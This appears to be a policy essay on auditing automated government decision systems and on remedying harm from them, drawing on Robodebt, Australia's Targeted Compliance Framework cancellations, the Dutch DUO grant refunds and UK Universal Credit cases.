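In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions (Recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, "with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making processes" (Recommendation 17.2). The body would examine technical matters as well as fairness, bias and ease of use. As candidates, the commission's report mentioned a strengthened OAIC (the information regulator) or a new AI safety commissioner.

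Kate Chaney told parliament, in a speech reported by The Medical Republic, that the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither. In Carney's account of the delay, a Senate committee endorsed both proposals in 2024, and that November the Attorney-General's Department began a consultation that drew more than 40 formal submissions. The consultation paper left out monitoring and enforcement entirely, and the work then reportedly stalled in committees of officials who disagreed about those subjects. In July 2026 the government committed itself to a framework under the Attorney-General, but gave too little detail for Carney to be optimistic.

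Neither of two other institutions is clearly the body the commission wanted. Australia established an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear, and part of its job is to coordinate the adoption of AI across government. In November 2026 the government also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator designed to prevent such security incidents would not necessarily check whether a benefits program follows the law.

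Kate Chaney's private member's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would use an existing institution, the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems (Kate Chaney MP, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026) and gain functions to review and audit them (OPAX). Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating and let officials override high-risk systems. The bill developed from Chaney's policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), in which she promised agencies "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements". More than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026), but a survey by a local member with a known position is weak evidence of national opinion.

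The bill is still before the lower house. OPAX records no votes on it and no stage after the day Chaney introduced it. An independent member's bill has little chance without government support, and most of the other bills that OPAX lists under Chaney's name have dropped off the parliamentary agenda. Her bill may have more influence as a model for the government's own framework.

### A new body or an existing one?

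An existing office can start auditing sooner than a new body. The Ombudsman already has investigators, legal powers to demand information and a steady supply of complaints to help it decide where to look. It has investigated the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, and its aged-care investigation took about six months from start to published report. A new body would need a statute, a budget, premises and staff before its first audit, and it would give complainants one more office to choose from. Small specialist bodies are also easy to close, as happened to the Administrative Review Council when it lost its funding.

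The case for a new body is that auditing software differs from handling complaints. The Ombudsman did not test whether the aged-care tool's results were clinically correct, and an office with mostly legal staff would find such a test difficult. A specialist body could employ statisticians and programmers, build tools for running invented cases, and reuse them across agencies. It could also start an audit without a complaint. Carney prefers a body that would combine monitoring with handling individual complaints. This follows a design by Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, which also makes review automatic in high-profile matters. He would have the oversight body, new or existing, decide whether agencies had been open enough about software they bought. If no supplier would sell on terms that allowed enough openness, the government would have to build its own software.

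Supporters of combining the two functions tend to overlook a conflict of interest. A body that has approved a system may be reluctant to uphold a later complaint about it, because that would expose its own mistake. Giving each function its own team and head would reduce the problem, and the national audit office could occasionally examine the body's work.

A technical audit unit within the Ombudsman's office seems the better first step for Australia, mainly because three years of waiting for something more ambitious have produced nothing. The office would also need the power to make a department suspend a faulty method, because departments can note its recommendations without acting on them. If parliament refuses to grant that power because it believes an ombudsman should persuade rather than command, that is a good reason to create a separate regulator.

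### Who should write the standard?

Whoever writes an auditing standard decides how many wrong refusals are acceptable and which groups the auditor must compare. Legislators have the strongest claim to make these choices, because voters can remove them and anyone can read a statute for free. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects every new provision that permits automated decisions to include safeguards, which gives parliament a chance to set terms each time. But legislators rarely have the expertise to specify a sampling method, and details in a statute are slow to change. New York City took from 2021 to July 2023 to put a fairly short law into operation, and the law left room for others to narrow its coverage, which was a crucial question.

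Audit offices can move faster. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its framework in 2021 and had reported on nine algorithms by the following year. Anyone can download the framework, and the auditors can revise it as they learn. Their legitimacy is indirect because their mandate comes from parliament. They also judge agencies against criteria they wrote themselves, so an agency that thinks a criterion is wrong has nobody neutral to ask. An office could reduce this problem by consulting the public on drafts and explaining which comments it rejected.

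International standards bodies have the widest technical expertise, and a supplier can follow one ISO standard in many countries. But the experts who draft these standards mostly depend on their employers to pay for their time, so a large software company can send people to years of meetings more easily than a welfare charity can. Industry members know how the systems work, but they also have an interest in requirements that their products already meet. Agreement is slow, as the missed European deadline showed. Carney quotes the legal scholar Justin Hurwitz's remark that "everyone seems to want" AI standards without agreeing on what they are backing.

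Public access is the clearest difference. ISO sells its standard on AI management for around 200 Swiss francs, and a claimant who wanted to argue that an agency had broken it would have to buy a copy. Harmonised standards are those that developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the public has an overriding interest in access to these standards because they form part of that law. The case concerned products such as toys, but the reasoning should also apply to the standards under the AI Act.

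A legislature should decide which systems need an audit, what happens to those that fail, and how much error to tolerate in each kind of decision, because these are political choices. An audit office can turn those choices into tests and update the tests every year. Standards bodies can supply technical methods, such as a common format for decision logs, which an agency could adopt without letting the standards body decide who bears the errors. A government that makes one of these bodies' standards compulsory should pay to publish it.

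## What should happen to past decisions once a fault is found?

When an auditor or a court finds a fault in a system, the people the system has already refused or charged are no better off until the agency corrects the decisions about them. The table sets out a procedure for this, with a proposal in the last column for who should be able to order each step. The agency should not have sole control, because it may save money by delaying.

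| Step | What the agency does | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the harmful function, including warning letters and debt collection | The official in charge, an oversight body or a court |
| Preserve | Copies the software version, data, results and internal advice | The official in charge, an oversight body or a court |
| Fix | Settles what the law requires, then changes the code and staff instructions | The agency's head or a court |
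| Identify | Searches all decisions for people the fault affected | The agency's head or an oversight body |
| Correct | Decides each case again or cancels the decisions in bulk | The agency's head or a court |
| Notify | Tells each person what went wrong, when, and what happens next | The agency's head or an oversight body |
| Repay | Returns money taken or withheld, without requiring a claim | The agency's head or a court |
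| Compensate | Pays for further losses, such as late fees or illness | A court, or officials outside the agency |
| Test | Has outsiders check the whole repaired process | An oversight body, which also approves the restart |
| Publish | Reports the cause, the number of people affected and the progress of repayment | An oversight body |

If programmers repair the code before anyone copies the old version, it may be impossible to reproduce the wrong decisions later. The pause should cover only the harmful function. For instance, the city with the faulty heating program should stop refusing people because of a disability pension but keep paying everyone else.

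The city can run the corrected program on the data from every past application and list the results that change. This will identify most of the people affected, but not pensioners who gave up halfway through the form, so the city also needs to announce the error and accept claims. If some households received too much, the city should normally let them keep the money, because they relied on its calculation.

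This method does not work if the law gives officials discretion, because no program can determine what an official would have decided. Australia had this problem after its software unlawfully cancelled job seekers' benefits.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who do not. Outsourced employment services record demerits, and someone with enough of them can enter a "penalty zone". In this zone, people lose one week's benefit the first time they fail to complete a task without a reasonable excuse, and two weeks' benefit the second time. The third time, the system cancels their payment, and they have to reapply and go four weeks without the benefit.

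Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that point unless the person had a reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether they had one. If not, the official recorded the failure and the software cancelled the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had changed the software or the officials' procedures, so the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure.

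The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, believed that the amendment merely supported existing practice. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, but after a meeting DEWR wrote that nobody had identified any effect on the agency. Later checks also missed the fault. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not be sure that anyone had compared the software with the law. One invented test case could have exposed the problem if the tester had asked how an official could find that someone had no excuse and still leave the payment in place.

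Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 985 unlawful payment cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but on average 16 per cent of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). These figures imply that First Nations users were about 4.5 times as likely as other users to lose a payment this way. They do not show where the disparity arose, but it may have started with the employment services, whose decisions influenced who reached the penalty zone and were often overturned later. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

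Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned it about the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but its secretary, the department's most senior official, did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the first warning had justified a pause but thought the draft advice clearly did. An unnecessary pause would have let some people keep a benefit that officials could lawfully have cancelled, while continuing risked unlawfully leaving people without income for at least four weeks.

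After the secretary's decision to pause cancellations, the system still cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the law. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning people that they could lose their payments for a kind of failure that no longer led to cancellation. DEWR announced the pause publicly later that month and began contacting the people affected in June, eleven months after the cancellations had stopped.

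### Who had to prove the loss?

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes a two-stage review. Officers first read the existing records. If the original decision had ignored relevant information in them, DEWR repaid the lost benefit. Otherwise, it asked the person for more information, for instance about illness, transport problems or family violence at the time.

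By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, a total of $936,124.80. Of these 651, 604 had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. Of the people it had not recommended for compensation, 54 had sent more information.

The Ombudsman found this remedy unfair because it made people search for old information to prove losses that the government had caused. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it, so someone might have to explain why they missed an appointment three years earlier without knowing which appointment it was. People who had borrowed money or paid penalties had to make a separate claim. The letter confirming compensation did not state the amount.

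DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss. On this view, a person lost nothing from the error if an official would have lawfully cancelled their payment anyway. This is a normal way to assess damages, but here it depended on guessing the outcome of a decision that nobody had made. The Ombudsman replied that a possible lawful cancellation did not change the fact that the actual one was unlawful. DEWR could have taken responsibility for the uncertainty by paying each person unless its records clearly showed that cancellation would have been justified.

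### Compensation and restart in 2026

DEWR has since identified problems with other kinds of cancellation. People whose payments are suspended have four weeks to get back in touch with their employment service, but from December 2020 an IT fault generally caused the system to cancel payments too early. In other cases, officials may not have properly used their discretion before cancelling the payments of people who had refused or left a job.

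DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out a simpler process for these people. DEWR has been emailing people in batches since October 2026 to invite them to apply. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and other losses of up to $250 in total need little evidence. Larger claims require documents such as bank statements or medical reports. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR promises that people can claim all their losses at once, that the invitation will explain what the cancellation was for and when it happened, and that it will invite people whose eligibility is in doubt. These changes address several of the Ombudsman's criticisms.

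People still have to apply for payment. In DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, the secretary argued that many people may have lost nothing, because a large majority of those who did not get back in touch reported having a job three months later. But a job after three months does not show that someone could pay the rent in the first month. Employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, so the government could look for people who had no earnings after a cancellation and pay them without an application.

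Cedar News reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation (*50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions*, 2026). Economic Justice Australia, whose members are community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally (cited in Antipoverty Centre, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026). If both figures are right, most of these people will have to find out about the scheme themselves unless DEWR sends many more invitations.

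The government set aside $44 million for repairs, human decision-makers and some compensation, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The IT system went offline for several months, as Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancelling payments for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspending payments for those who refuse work. Before restarting, DEWR cleared everyone's recorded failures, lifted all active suspensions and corrected how the software calculates the four weeks. The kind of cancellation that affected the 964 people remains paused, and DEWR expects to resume it in early 2027, after putting human decision-makers in place.

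Simon Duggan, the current secretary, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume each function only once he was satisfied that it would operate lawfully. The department responsible for the fault therefore decides whether its own repair has worked. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software and could not give assurance that the software's decisions were sound. The review did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). An outside test of the whole process, from first demerit to cancellation, would be better evidence that the repair works.

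The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations opposed the restart and called for full back-pay for everyone affected. The 2022 amendments also required the secretary to establish the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who use digital employment services. According to DEWR, the framework was still a draft in late October 2026.

### Repay everyone or decide case by case?

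Suppose an agency used a faulty method to charge 10,000 people 1,000 each, and 8,000 of them owed nothing. The table compares three remedies. It assumes that a review costs 300 and is always correct, and that half of those who owed money and half of those who owed nothing would apply if a remedy required it.

| | Wronged people repaid | Paid to people who owed the money | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
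|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repay everyone | 8,000 | 2.0 million | 0 | 10.0 million |
| Review every case | 8,000 | 0 | 3.0 million | 11.0 million |
| Review those who apply | 4,000 | 0 | 1.5 million | 5.5 million |

The third remedy is the cheapest for the agency mainly because 4,000 wronged people never get their money back. Reviewing every case costs more than repaying everyone, since each review costs 300 but saves only 200 on average (20 per cent of 1,000). If the charges were 10,000 each, a review would save 2,000 on average, more than it costs. An agency could therefore repay small sums automatically and review large ones at its own expense. In those reviews, the agency would have to prove that the person owed the money.

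The same calculation suggests that DEWR gained little from its individual reviews. By December 2025, it had not recommended compensation for 313 people. Paying each of them the average of $1,445 would have cost about $450,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 964 people whose cases it reviewed. If a review cost more than that, paying everyone would have been cheaper, and it would have been faster in any case. DEWR has not published the cost of a review, but collecting records from two agencies and an employment service takes time.

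The Dutch government gave a blanket refund to the students whom DUO had accused of misusing their grants. It set aside €61 million for this in 2024, roughly €6,100 per student. Because DUO had selected students in a discriminatory way, the government treated the evidence against them as unlawfully obtained. Refunds therefore also went to students who really had lived with their parents while claiming the higher grant. Reinvestigating would have meant establishing where someone lived up to twelve years earlier, often from little more than neighbours' recollections, though the blanket refund may seem unfair to students who told the truth and received less. A refund does not cover further losses, such as those of a student who dropped out after losing the grant. In 2026 the government put €80 million towards compensation.

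Australia also repaid people in bulk after Robodebt, which had calculated debts by averaging yearly income. The government refunded what people had paid on these debts, even if a proper calculation would have shown that they owed something. Recalculating the debts would have required evidence, years later, of what each person had earned each fortnight. RNZ (2025) puts the repayments at more than $720 million and the demands the government dropped at $400 million, while The Conversation puts the repayments at $751 million.

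These refunds did not compensate people for the distress and hardship the debts had caused. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government paid a further $112 million. The royal commission later uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the first settlement and approved a new one. The case now included a claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly act beyond their powers. If an agency preserves and discloses its records early, people have a better chance of a fair settlement the first time.

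The second settlement adds $475 million in compensation and up to $60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments expected to start in mid-2028. Offering both is sensible because people with unusually large losses can decide whether to wait longer for a more accurate amount. The payments do not count as income for benefits, which prevents the government from taking some of the money back through lower benefits, but people may still have to report a higher bank balance.

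SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, so compensation will average about $3,800 per person. The first settlement covered about 400,000 people, which suggests that many people with a valid claim did not register for the second, although the two groups may not be identical and some people may have suffered no harm beyond the debt itself. RNZ puts the total cost of repayment and compensation, including the second settlement, at $2.4 billion.

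Australia chose flat payments for people affected by income apportionment, the older method of spreading pay across benefit fortnights. According to TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, people get back the whole of a debt below $200, but only $200 for debts up to $1,999, $400 for debts up to $4,999 and $600 for larger debts. They must apply by 29 January 2027. The median debt is $330, so the typical payment is $200, which hardly justifies a detailed review. But someone with a debt of $4,999 gets back only 8 per cent of it and may have lost far more than that to the faulty method.

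When an agency has taken money unlawfully, it should generally return it without asking for proof, unless the sums are large and reliable records exist. Further losses, such as illness or the loss of a flat, are better assessed individually, because an agency cannot tell from its files who suffered them. The same officials should not decide both whether their agency made a mistake and how much to pay for it. Australia already has one route outside the agency, the "act of grace" payment, which the Department of Finance assesses, according to Services Australia's *Claim compensation from us*.

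### Is the system too expensive to rebuild?

An agency may accept that its system harms people but argue that fixing it would cost too much. The British government made this argument about Universal Credit, where an early payday could put two months' wages into one monthly assessment period.

This cost some people money because working parents and some disabled people can earn a certain amount each period before their benefit falls. Suppose this work allowance is £300 and the benefit falls by 63p for each further pound, the rate in 2020. A mother who earns £900 a month should lose £378 of benefit in each of two periods, or £756 in total. If both wages are paid in the first period, she loses £945 then and nothing in the second. She is £189 worse off, although her earnings have not changed, because she cannot use the second period's allowance. The varying payments also make it harder to budget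 for rent.

In *Johnson*, the Department for Work and Pensions argued that an exception would add cost and complexity to an automated system built around fixed periods. The Court of Appeal still found it irrational not to solve the problem, partly because the problem affected tens of thousands of people and discouraged some of them from working, contrary to the benefit's purpose.

The government was able to correct the fault without rebuilding Universal Credit. From November 2020, new regulations let officials move a monthly wage into a different assessment period if two had fallen in the same one. The change did not cover people paid every four weeks, who also receive two wages in some periods. Sharon Pantellerisco, who was paid this way, lost part of her benefits under a cap that would not have applied if she had received the same wages monthly. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled against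 her, holding that the rule was not irrational. The courts therefore accept some unfair results to keep a system simple, and intervene only if the refusal to correct them is unreasonable.

An agency that makes this argument should separate the cost of changing the software from the cost of paying people what they should have received. The agency should have been paying that money all along, so it is not a cost of the repair. Suppose 50,000 people each lose £189 twice a year, or about £19 million a year in total. A £10 million repair would prevent more than £10 million of losses in its first seven months. If a full rebuild is too expensive, officials can correct cases by hand, as they now do for some Universal Credit claimants, or the agency can pause the harmful function, as DEWR did.

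The British regulations also did not apply to earlier periods, so they did not repay what claimants had already lost.
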